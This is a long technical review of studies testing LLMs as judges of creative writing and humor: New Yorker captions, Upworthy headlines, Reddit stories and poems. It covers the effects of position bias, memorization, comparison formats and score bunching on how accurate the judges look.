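One of the missed cues is the question mark. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but Opus's choices reflected less than half of this effect, and the untrained small model favored such headlines. In one pair, both models chose "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" over "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." The second headline got clicks from 1.20% of the people who saw it, against 0.27% for the Batman headline. Jung and An picked this example because both models got it wrong, so it does not indicate how often the error occurs.

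Clicks are also an imperfect measure of preference. People may click on a headline they find tacky, and a judge that chose the better-written one would then be marked wrong. But Opus was asked directly which headline got more clicks, so its wrong answers here still count as errors, even if people's clicks differ from their taste.

### Easy pairs

All of these tests leave out close contests. Jung and An used the most clearly separated pair from each experiment, and only if the difference in click rates was statistically significant, which left 67% of the experiments in their test period. LitBench requires a 25% gap in upvotes. Most caption tests compare the top ten captions with ones ranked at least a thousand places lower.

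Accuracy falls quickly as the gap in rank narrows. In Vural and colleagues' results, o3 scored 69.1% when comparing the top ten entries with those ranked 1,000 to 1,009, but only 54.6% when comparing entries ranked 30 to 39 with those ranked 300 to 309. The reported percentages imply about 350 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, so 54.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The non-experts' accuracy fell from 54.7% to 52.3%.

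Leaving out close pairs makes sense, since their vote-based order may be wrong. But a judge used to pick the best of ten captions from one model will often be comparing captions of similar quality. Its accuracy on pairs with wide gaps probably overstates how well it will do there.

Spangher and colleagues chose harder pairs for a caption data set that they left out of their comparison across fields. They matched the editors' three finalists against the 20 captions that the crowd rated highest among those the editors passed over, so a judge can't do well merely by spotting which caption would be popular. But because the correct answer is the editors' choice, the pairs test editorial taste and cannot replace a test on closely ranked captions.

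### Voters who chose to vote

The voters in these data sets rated cartoons on a magazine's site, read amateur fiction on Reddit or came across Upworthy links between 2013 and 2015, mostly through social media. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged. None of the tests above checks whether a judge that predicts one group's votes well also predicts another's on the same texts.

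Some evidence suggests that models predict preferences better when they know the audience. Jung and An also had Claude Sonnet guess which news article a particular reader would click, out of those the reader had seen. It was right 28.7% of the time when given only the articles and 38.1% when also given the reader's click history, compared with 21.8% for random guessing. The effect might be smaller for humor, because choosing between two captions probably depends less on personal interests than choosing a news topic does.

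### Winners in the training data

A model may also have been trained on the winning texts, since The New Yorker publishes its finalists and Upworthy published only its winning headlines. A model acting as judge could then choose a text because it is familiar, and would be less accurate on new texts. If the model had learned publicly released ratings, it could reproduce the crowd's preferences even more directly from memory.

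The GPT-4 scores in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* are partly consistent with the model remembering particular captions. GPT-4 did slightly better than people on the editors' finalists, which the magazine had printed, and much worse than people on crowd favorites that had not become finalists. The prompt also described GPT-4 as well versed in the contest's history. But T5, which was trained on other contests, also did better on finalists than on crowd favorites. A recognizable style among finalists could therefore explain the pattern without any memory of particular captions.

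Vural and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Condé Nast, the New Yorker's publisher, which lets OpenAI show the magazine's content in its products. They say the partnership may have given OpenAI's models more exposure to the magazine's style, but does not imply that OpenAI trained on contest captions.

People can have the same advantage. A professional captionist in Vural and colleagues' study got every pair right on a task built from finalists, but only 60% and 40% on the two sets built from crowd ranks. The researchers attribute the gap to the difference between editorial and popular taste. Someone who has followed the contest for years might also remember the finalists.

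Jung and An tested directly for memorization. They gave their small model the first half of each of 600 headlines, half of them winners, and had it write the rest. It completed only one headline exactly, and it reproduced no more of the winners' wording than of the losers'. This is reasonably good evidence that the small model had not memorized the winners word for word. The test does not rule out vaguer familiarity, and Jung and An did not run it on Opus or the other commercial judges.

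LitBench includes only stories posted after January 2, 2023, so they can't be in the training data of models with earlier cutoffs. The judges it evaluates were all released in 2024 or 2025, though, and their training data could include stories from 2023. Upvote counts are less likely than the stories to appear in training data in a form a model could learn from, but nobody has measured this for LitBench.

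The caption contest allows a cleaner test because it produces new captions and votes every week. A researcher could compare a judge's score on contests held after its training cutoff with its score on older contests of similar difficulty. A clear drop on the new contests would suggest that memorization had raised the judge's score on the older ones.

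## Experiments that change the comparison format

Most of the caption tests described so far compare two captions at a time. Zhang and colleagues also showed their judges twenty captions at once, ten from each tier, and asked which ten were funnier. GPT-4 models generally did better on this task, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that comparing groups makes a language model's judgments much more reliable. Their results support a weaker claim, because the gain varies a lot between setups and the group format needed a correction for a strong position bias.

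### Ten captions against ten

The study used two group formats to compare the top ten captions with those ranked 1,000 to 1,009, the same tiers as in its pairwise test. In an overall group comparison, the judge sees all ten captions from each tier and chooses the funnier group. In a best-pick comparison, the judge sees the same groups, picks the funniest caption in each and then chooses the funnier of the two.

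The group prompts that Zhang and colleagues printed also begin with five solved examples, but each example compares two single captions, so the model never sees a solved group comparison. The two groups follow, labeled A and B. The model must reply with only a letter in the overall format, but it reasons step by step before giving the letter in the best-pick format. A difference in results between the two formats could therefore come from the written reasoning as well as from the question.

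| Judge and what it saw | Pairs (%) | Groups, overall (%) | Groups, best pick (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, human-written description | 66.5 | 77.5 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, description by GPT-4o | 67 | 73 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, description by GPT-4 with vision | 66 | 74 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, cartoon | 61 | 63 | – |
| GPT-4o, cartoon | 60.5 | 74 | 70.5 |
| Workers, description by GPT-4o | 61.7 | 59.2 | 56 |
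| Workers, cartoon | 60.8 | 57.5 | 63.7 |
| Former New Yorker cartoon editor, cartoon | – | 94.3 | – |

Each model score comes from 200 comparisons and has a standard error of 3.0 to 3.5 points. The standard errors given for people imply that each group score comes from 500 to 1,300 worker judgments. They also imply that the editor made 70 judgments and got 66 right.

The models scored higher when comparing groups overall than when comparing pairs in all five setups. Best-pick results were less consistent. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher than it did on pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about 6 points lower. Workers did slightly worse when comparing groups overall than when comparing pairs, though the drop is within sampling error.

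### What averaging would predict

A judge might do better on groups simply because its mistakes about individual captions partly cancel out. The calculation below illustrates how large this effect could be. The only inputs Zhang and colleagues measured are the accuracies.

Suppose the judge's impression of a caption is the caption's real appeal to the crowd plus some error. For one caption from each tier, the difference between the two impressions has a mean of $d$ in favor of the higher tier and a standard deviation of $s$. If this difference is normally distributed, the judge picks the higher-tier caption with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. GPT-4 Turbo's 66.5% accuracy on pairs corresponds to $d/s = 0.426$.

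Now let the judge average its impressions of $n$ captions on each side. The expected difference is still $d$, but the variation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n} \times \frac{d}{s}\right)$$

With ten captions a side, accuracy would rise to $\Phi(1.35)$, or about 91%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 77.5%, which is what the formula gives for about three captions a side. That estimate is very rough, since moving either score by one standard error can put it anywhere between two and five. It also varies widely by setup. With the cartoon, it is about six captions for GPT-4o but only 1.4 for GPT-4 Turbo.

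The formula assumes normal variation, equal weight for every caption and independent errors. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. The conference slides of Zhang and colleagues show ten human captions for a cartoon of aliens at a mall, and four of them are puns on business names, including "To Bed, Bath, and Beyond!" and "Dairy Queen, that must be their leader". A judge that undervalues this kind of pun will make much the same mistake on all four, and averaging will not remove it.

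If the errors on any two captions in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ captions are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.24 is enough to reduce ten captions to about three. It would also limit what larger groups could achieve, because even an unlimited number of captions would be worth only about four independent ones, for an accuracy of 81%. Unequal weights could produce the same result, for example if the model mostly reacts to the first few captions or to one that stands out. Running the test with groups of two, five and twenty captions, in shuffled order, would help to separate these explanations.

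The same model predicts a smaller gain for best pick, because the judge does not use its impressions of the other eighteen captions when it makes the final choice. If appeal and error vary equally in both tiers, a judge with 66.5% accuracy on pairs should reach about 77% on best pick. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60%, so something besides the unused impressions must have lowered its score. Perhaps it often chose the wrong favorite after writing out its reasoning, but no experiment tested this.

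If workers' errors had been independent across captions, averaging would have raised their accuracy from about 62% to 83%, but they achieved only 59%. They may have skimmed, since each question contained twenty captions. Their tastes may also have differed from those of the contest's voters in ways that affected many captions at once, and reading more captions would not correct that difference.

The editor's 94.3% is less extreme than it looks, because under the same assumptions a judge needs only about 69% accuracy on single pairs to score 94% on groups. Zhang and colleagues report no pairwise score for him, so it is unclear how much the group format raised his score. Vural and colleagues found that a professional captionist scored 60% on single pairs, but this is weak evidence of the editor's pairwise accuracy. The captionist was probably a different person, and with 15 questions the score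 has a standard error of almost 13 points. The editor was presumably Mankoff, a co-author of the Zhang study, and he may have recognized some captions from contests he edited.

### How firm the gain is

GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 66.5% to 77.5% is about 2.5 times its standard error, if the two sets of answers are independent. GPT-4o's improvement with the cartoon, from 60.5% to 74%, is 2.9 times its standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. But the rise from 67% to 73% with GPT-4o's descriptions is only 1.3 times its standard error, and the rise from 61% to 63% is no evidence of a gain.

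These results make it likely that the overall group format helped at least some of the judges, but they do not show how large the benefit typically is. Four of the five setups used a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and three of those differed only in who had written the description. Zhang and colleagues then chose the best-scoring setup in each group format as the standard judge for the rest of their study, so those two judges' scores are probably somewhat inflated.

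### Position bias and the tuned threshold

In group comparisons without written reasoning, the GPT-4 models strongly favored option A. For some cartoons, they chose A even after Zhang and colleagues swapped the two groups. This bias makes many of the judge's answers uninformative. If a judge always chose A on 40% of comparisons, and was right on half of those and 85% of the rest, it would score only 71%.

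Zhang and colleagues corrected the bias with the model's log probabilities, which show how strongly it leaned toward each letter before answering. Let $s_i^A$ and $s_i^B$ be the log probabilities of A and B in comparison $i$. Normally, the model chooses A whenever $s_i^A - s_i^B$ is above zero. The corrected rule requires a larger lead:

$$\hat{f}_\tau = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } s_i^A - s_i^B > \tau \\ B & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

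To set the threshold $\tau$, the researchers took $m$ comparisons where they knew the crowd's preference $y_i$ and picked the value that gave the most correct answers:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = \hat{f}_\tau(x_i^A, x_i^B)\}$$

For example, suppose the model gives A a probability of 80% when group X is in position A, and 60% when group Y is. The log probabilities of A and B differ by 1.39 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. With a threshold of zero, the model chooses A both times, so it chooses group X once and group Y once. With a threshold of 0.9, it chooses A in the first case and B in the second, which is group X both times.

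Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold on crowd labels from a small validation set, which researchers normally keep separate from the test set. A single threshold cannot teach a model much about humor, but the 77.5% is the score of a model that had received this adjustment as well as five solved examples. Someone who copies only the prompt may get a lower score.

Another remedy, which needs no labels, is to run each comparison twice, with the options in both orders, and average the probabilities. In the example, group X gets 80% in one order and 40% in the other, so it wins with an average of 60%. This doubles the number of model calls, but it also works when the strength of the bias varies between comparisons, as long as the bias is the same in both orders. When the bias varies this way, a fixed threshold would be too high for some comparisons and too low for others.

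A judge that passes the swap test can still disagree with people. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested an LLM judge on 30 pairs of creative texts, each rated by one human reviewer. When the texts swapped places, the judge kept the same verdict on writing quality for 83.3% of pairs, but it agreed with the reviewer on only 40%. Reviewers could also declare a tie, so guessing would score less than 50%. Even so, the judge's agreement with the reviewers seems to have been barely better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.08 (zero means chance-level agreement).

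When asked instead which text followed the instructions better, the judge was less consistent (76.7%) but agreed with the reviewers more often (63.3%). Thirty pairs with one reviewer each are too few to measure either rate precisely.

### Which group and which caption

Choosing the better group does not identify the best caption. Suppose group A has one brilliant caption and nine weak ones, while group B has ten fairly good ones. Someone comparing two writers might reasonably choose B, because its author is usually funnier, but a magazine that will print only one caption should choose A. Best pick is meant for choices like the magazine's, but neither GPT-4 Turbo nor the workers were clearly better at it than at judging pairs.

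The 77.5% also does not measure accuracy on individual captions, where the same model with the same descriptions was right only 66.5% of the time. The wide gap between the tiers makes the group test easier than a comparison of two good models, as it does for single pairs.

### One caption out of ten

In each of the 200 caption questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the model reads a short description of a cartoon and picks the funniest of ten captions, so random guessing would score 10%.

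Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reprinted the first five questions in *BIG-bench Extra Hard Commonsense Tasks* and answered them himself, getting one right. For the cartoon of a kitchen full of padlocks and bear traps, he preferred "Yes. Or we could try willpower", but the official answer was "I don't know about you, but I'm thinking takeout." Davis called the task "very largely a matter of taste" and doubted that human raters would agree strongly. Five questions are too few to measure anyone's skill, since a guesser would get at least one right 41% of the time, but the example shows how many reasonable answers are scored as wrong.

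Low scores on this task can also be misleading because a judge of the same ability can score much lower on ten options than on pairs. The judge from the averaging model is right on 66.5% of pairs. If all nine wrong answers were as weak as captions from places 1,000 to 1,009, it would find the top caption only about 22% of the time, because an error on any one of the nine can put another caption ahead.

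The best overall score on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* has risen from 44.8% in 2025 to 74.4%, achieved by Google's Gemma 4 31B. This is only weak evidence of progress on captions, which make up one of the benchmark's 23 tasks. A model could score 20% on captions and 77% on every other task and still have a plain average above 74%.

### Scoring one text at a time

Pointwise rating, in which the judge scores one text at a time, is the closest format to the caption contest's own voting. It requires only ten scores for ten captions, while judging every pair takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if each pair is shown in both orders.

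Scores are useful only if a 7 means the same thing for every text. *UniCreative* (2026), a study of how to train writing models, argues that it often does not, and that comparing texts directly also removes differences caused by assignment difficulty. Its pairwise judge, trained for the task, agreed with the reference preferences 80.7% of the time, compared with about 78% for the best competing classifiers. This gap does not isolate the effect of the format, because the systems also differed in other ways, including whether they wrote out reasons.

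Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a more direct test by giving the same models the same texts in different formats. On 2,985 pairs of chatbot responses, GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it chose between two responses and 88.0% accurate when it scored them separately. Three small open models were instead 5 to 8 points more accurate when they scored the responses separately. These figures use the better of each model's results with and without written reasoning. Wang and colleagues think a model needs to be fairly capable to make good use of two texts in one prompt.

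The responses in that test concerned chat, safety and reasoning, where people probably agree much more about what makes a good answer than they do about what makes a good joke. The results are a reason to try both formats on captions, but they do not show which will work better.

Pairwise verdicts can also suggest a clear winner when the judge has barely any preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini score pairs of responses and also choose a winner from each pair. The scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, on a 10-point scale. The models still picked winners when forced to choose, and on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A small score gap is a useful warning that the choice may be unstable, but it doesn't prove that people would find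 the texts equally good, because the scores may be too coarse to register a real difference.

Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each score 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores' correlations with the average of nine human ratings were only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, so noisy human ratings can't explain the low correlations. Only a fifth of the answers were to writing tasks, and much larger models might do better.

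Pointwise judges also improve when they have something to compare a text with. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges scored responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response counted as the winner. Adding a reference answer to the prompt raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A caption judge could similarly receive a caption of known rank for the same cartoon, but the benefit may be smaller because a good caption can be funny in a different way from the reference.

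### Using the probabilities behind a score

A model that scores a caption 7 usually also gives some probability to 6 and 8. Suppose it gives caption X a 10% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. For caption Y, the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%. Both captions get a 7 if the researcher uses only the most likely score (the mode). The probability-weighted average (the mean) is 7.2 for X and 6.8 for Y, so X ranks higher.

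Wang and colleagues tested four models with different formats on two data sets of chatbot responses, and the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. One reason is that the mean breaks ties. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9, the mode tied 17% of pairs. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, while a tie earns only 50% credit.

Asking the model to reason before scoring often removed this advantage. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's score distributions had a standard deviation of 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning steers the model into one line of argument and reduces its initial uncertainty. When they used the mean of the scores, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Written reasoning could also help explain GPT-4 Turbo's poor best-pick results, since the best-pick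 prompt required it and the overall prompt did not. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the formats with the reasoning switched.

Unlike a single predicted winner, probabilities might also show how divided a crowd is. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the squared error between the judge's prediction and the human preference, which penalizes misplaced confidence. When GPT-4o scored the items in each pair separately, on one data set with several human votes per pair, this error was 0.097 with the mean and 0.145 with the mode.

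When a model's probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can estimate them by running the model repeatedly on the same comparison. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) ran Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 times on each pair of responses, in random order, and compared the share of runs that favored each response with the share of people who preferred it. With 50 runs, the model's estimated share has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

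The resulting shares also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The study raised it to 1.2 to imitate the variation among people. An option that would get 80% at a temperature of 1 would get about 76% at 1.2. The researcher therefore partly determines the spread of answers, and only a comparison with real votes can show whether it resembles the spread among readers.

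### Poems in batches

A judge can also rank a whole list of texts. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, tested this on 90 poems: 30 from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from less selective magazines and 30 from an amateur forum where they had received no praise. The researchers measured success with Spearman's rank correlation between the model's order and these three levels. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order.

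| How the model saw the poems | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, sorted into three levels | GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| One at a time, sorted into three levels | Claude 3 Opus | 0.57 |
| All 90 at once, ranked by quality | Claude 3 Opus | 0.57 |
| 15 at a time, ranked by quality | Claude 3 Opus | 0.87 |
| 15 at a time, ranked by quality | GPT-4o | 0.82 |

When the models rated one poem at a time, they tended to avoid the lowest level. An older GPT-4 model placed 58 of the 90 poems in the middle and none at the bottom. The batch prompts prevented this by requiring the model to give the worst poem a 1 and the best a 5. However, GPT-4o produced a complete ranking in only 3 of 20 attempts when given all 90 poems, although it always did so when given 15.

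Seeing poems together accounts for only part of the improvement. Sawicki and colleagues used 100 random batches and averaged each poem's positions across the 17 or so batches it appeared in. In the one-at-a-time test, the models sorted each poem only once. Averaging 17 separate scores per poem would have been a fairer comparison. Every batch also contained exactly five poems from each level, which a real set of submissions would not.

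Part of the match may come from the models recognizing a well-known poet, or a poem from their training data, rather than judging the writing. The prompts asked for each poem's author and title in the output, so the models apparently had this information.

These results also measure agreement with editors, and the public seems to have tended to prefer the opposite. In an earlier study that Sawicki and colleagues describe, non-expert readers' quality ratings of the same poems had a correlation of −0.33 with the three levels. If both studies calculated their correlations in the same way, a judge with a correlation of 0.87 to those levels can have a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the readers' ratings. Claude was therefore probably a poor predictor of what those readers liked, even though judging in batches made it much better at predicting where a poem had appeared.

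### What each format can answer

The formats differ in what they can establish and in how many runs they need to test ten new captions. The counts below include both orders of each comparison.

| Format | Question it can answer | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Roughly how good is each caption? | 10 |
| All pairs | Which of any two captions is better? | 90 |
| Ranked list | What is the order within this set? | 1 per shuffled list |
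| Choice of one | Which caption is the favorite? | 1 per shuffled list |
| Groups, overall | Which of two sets is better on the whole? | 2 for two sets of ten |
| Groups, best pick | Which of two sets has the better top caption? | 2 for two sets of ten |

Pairwise verdicts can also produce a ranked list. The Bradley–Terry method behind *HumorRank* does this by finding the strengths $\theta_i$ that best fit all the results together:

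$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The method gives a competitor more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and it doesn't require every pair to be compared. It averages out random errors but keeps any bias that affects most of the verdicts, such as a preference for longer jokes.

Scoring the ten captions separately and then comparing only the top three in pairs would take 16 calls instead of 90. But the pairwise step may add little, since o3 did barely better than guessing when both captions came from the upper part of the ranking. If several captions are that close, a small panel of readers is probably a better way to choose between them.

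## Studies with recruited readers and trained raters

Researchers who recruit their own readers, unlike those who rely on public votes, can control who judges the texts, what the readers know about the author and which texts they see. They can also ask about originality or surprise as well as overall liking, and mix human and AI texts without telling readers which is which.

Hiding the source matters because people rate a text lower when they believe a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with a total of 27,491 participants in which an AI label lowered readers' ratings. If readers know who wrote a text and the model judging it does not, the label may cause some of their disagreement.

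However, recruited panels are usually small. The likely winners in the New Yorker contest get at least a thousand ratings each, while four of the panels described below supplied only about two to four judgments per text or pair. Recruits also read on request, and they may not share the tastes of people who seek out cartoons or amateur fiction.

### Two hundred stories and a scale with no room at the top

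*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared people's ratings of 200 short stories with an LLM judge's. Half of the stories came from human writers on r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum also used for LitBench. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 of the others, using different premises from the same forum. Each story's source was hidden from both the people and the judge.

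The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, one at a time, and repeated the scoring three times. The human raters were 115 academics, students and people from other backgrounds. They completed 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story. Tutone and colleagues do not report how well these raters agreed.

| Dimension | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
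|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the AI stories significantly higher on two of the 11 dimensions, elaboration and authenticity, and their ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly on the rest. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so it favored AI prose in general rather than its own.

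The judge and the human readers differed less than the significance tests suggest. People also gave the AI stories higher average scores on ten of the 11 dimensions, all except surprise. On creativity, the AI stories led by 0.11 points among people and 0.10 points with the judge. Only the judge's difference is significant, mainly because its scores barely varied. Each average from the human ratings has a standard error of 0.09, so readers' true preference on creativity could range from about 0.14 points in favor of the human stories to 0.36 in favor of the AI ones. On fluency and authenticity, though, the judge's gap was two to three times as large as the people's.

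Translation may also have made the two sets seem more alike to people. Ninety-one percent of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading AI-written sentences.

### How much of the weak correlation is due to bunching

A judge could overrate AI prose and still be good at telling strong human stories from weak ones. Tutone and colleagues therefore compared the judge's scores with people's on the 100 human stories alone, using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. Of the 11 dimensions, elaboration had the highest correlation, at 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

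The creativity figure is hard to interpret because so many scores were tied at the top. An average of 4.90 means that the 100 human stories fell short of a perfect score by 10 points in total. If the judge's three runs usually agreed, no more than about ten stories scored below 5. There are 4,950 ways to pair up 100 stories, and a judge that gives ten of them a 4 and the rest a 5 puts only 900 of those pairs in any order. Even if those ten were exactly the stories that people found least creative, the correlation would be limited to about

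$$\tau_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{10 \times 90}{4{,}950}} = 0.43$$

or slightly more if people's averages also contained ties. The observed 0.23 is about half of that maximum. Bunching alone could therefore make a judge with quite similar taste look like a poor one.

Bunching in the judge's scores can't explain the result for surprise. The judge's average there was 4.77, which allows about 23 stories to score below 5 and a correlation as high as about 0.60, yet the observed correlation was practically zero. Novelty scores were spread even more widely, and their correlation was not statistically significant either. Elaboration scores were nearly as bunched as creativity scores but had the highest correlation of all. The judge's ratings seem to have roughly matched people's ratings for detail, but not for surprise.

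The judge's scores varied most on usefulness and still had no significant correlation with people's scores. This would be even stronger evidence against the bunching explanation if the judge had seen the premise. Usefulness is defined by whether a story answers the original request, but the printed prompt gave the judge only the definition and the story, so it was probably guessing what the request had been.

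The wording of the scale may have caused some of the bunching. People rated stories from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge's instructions reserved a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality being rated. A competent but ordinary story can contain clear evidence of creativity. A ten-point scale, direct comparisons, or the probabilities that Wang and colleagues used behind each score might have separated many of the tied stories.

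Noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation, but by an unknown amount because the figure for agreement between raters is missing. If two raters' scores for the same story have a correlation of 0.3, and scores are normally distributed, a judge with perfect knowledge of readers' average opinion would reach a tau of only about 0.49 against the average of 2.2 ratings. If the raters' correlation is 0.1, the limit drops to about 0.29, and 0.23 would be an excellent result.

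The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and for five other dimensions. These scores can't be used to rank the five models that wrote the stories, whatever people thought of them.

### Pairs chosen by trained annotators

Direct comparisons avoid the problem of tied scores. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a test that first appeared in 2025 and contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote all the texts, so a general liking for AI prose cannot raise or lower a judge's score. The assignments cover 51 types of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals.

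An automatic filter first removed about 15% of the texts because they had serious grammatical errors, were factually inconsistent or ignored the assignment. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and publishable, while a 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair of texts entered the test only if their scores differed by at least one point, they did not differ greatly in length, and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better.

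The agreement rule is a weak filter. If none of the three annotators scores the two texts equally, at least two will always prefer the same one, even if all three choose at random. Most of the filtering therefore depends on the score gap. The experiments tested 21 models but no human readers, so there is no held-out human baseline for judging the models' scores.

Fourteen zero-shot judges, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 53.9% across the two languages, which Ying and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from guessing. Individual judges varied widely, however. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. Both were clearly better than chance, since the standard error with 1,200 pairs is about 1.4 points.

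OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. The Chinese result is about four standard errors below 50%, which suggests that o3 consistently preferred a kind of text that the annotators had learned to mark down. Yet o3 did clearly better than chance on New Yorker captions that were far apart in rank. Success with one kind of creative text and one group of raters evidently does not carry over to another.

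Humor was among the harder genres for the 14 judges. They averaged 48.9% on the English pairs in the category "Funny", which includes fan fiction and internet slang. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.5%.

Ying and colleagues also emphasize how much a judge's accuracy varies by genre, but several of these categories contain very few pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. These percentages are consistent with 25 and 23 pairs, which would give each a standard error of about 10 points. The Chinese poetry scores are consistent with only 11 pairs, so one answer would change a score by nine points.

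### The 81.8% result

The paper's summary contrasts the judges' 53.9% with 81.8% for "generative reward models". Reward models are trained on human preferences to score or compare texts, and generative ones write out their reasoning first. But 81.8% is the English score of only one of the three such models that Ying and colleagues tested.

| Reward model that reasons first | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
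|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |

The other two models also reason before they answer, so reasoning can't explain why the first model did so much better. Zero-shot judges with built-in reasoning also did no better than the rest. The first model's training may have suited these pairs especially well, but one strong result out of three isn't enough to identify the cause.

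Differences in length might have helped judges identify the preferred text. The lengths of the preferred English texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, about three times the 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be similar if the two texts in each pair were close in length, so the pairs are not closely matched. Ying and colleagues may be right that creative writing varies more in length than formulaic writing, but a judge could still gain accuracy by choosing any unusually long text. Counting how often the longer text won, as Fein and colleagues did for LitBench, would help show whether length made a difference.

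The table of reward models also seems to contain an error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B come from different developers and differ greatly in size, but their English accuracies match to a tenth of a point in seven of eight genres and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. Both average 46.8% overall. Two independent models would hardly ever match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. This makes the average for ordinary reward models (52.7%) unreliable, but does not affect the figures for the zero-shot judges.

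### Newer judges on the same texts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave 526 of these pairs to newer models in June 2026. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. With a plain prompt, eight judge setups averaged 57.7%. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on scored highest, at 63.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. Adding written criteria raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.6 points but left the others almost unchanged or slightly worse. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

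Chen and colleagues also report how often a judge picked a different text when the two texts swapped places. Each such pair contributes exactly half a point, because the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. The last column below excludes these pairs and gives the judge's accuracy on pairs where it picked the same text in both orders, assuming it always gave a usable answer.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Changed its choice after the swap (%) | Accuracy on the other pairs (%) |
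|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9 | 21.3 | 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 55 |

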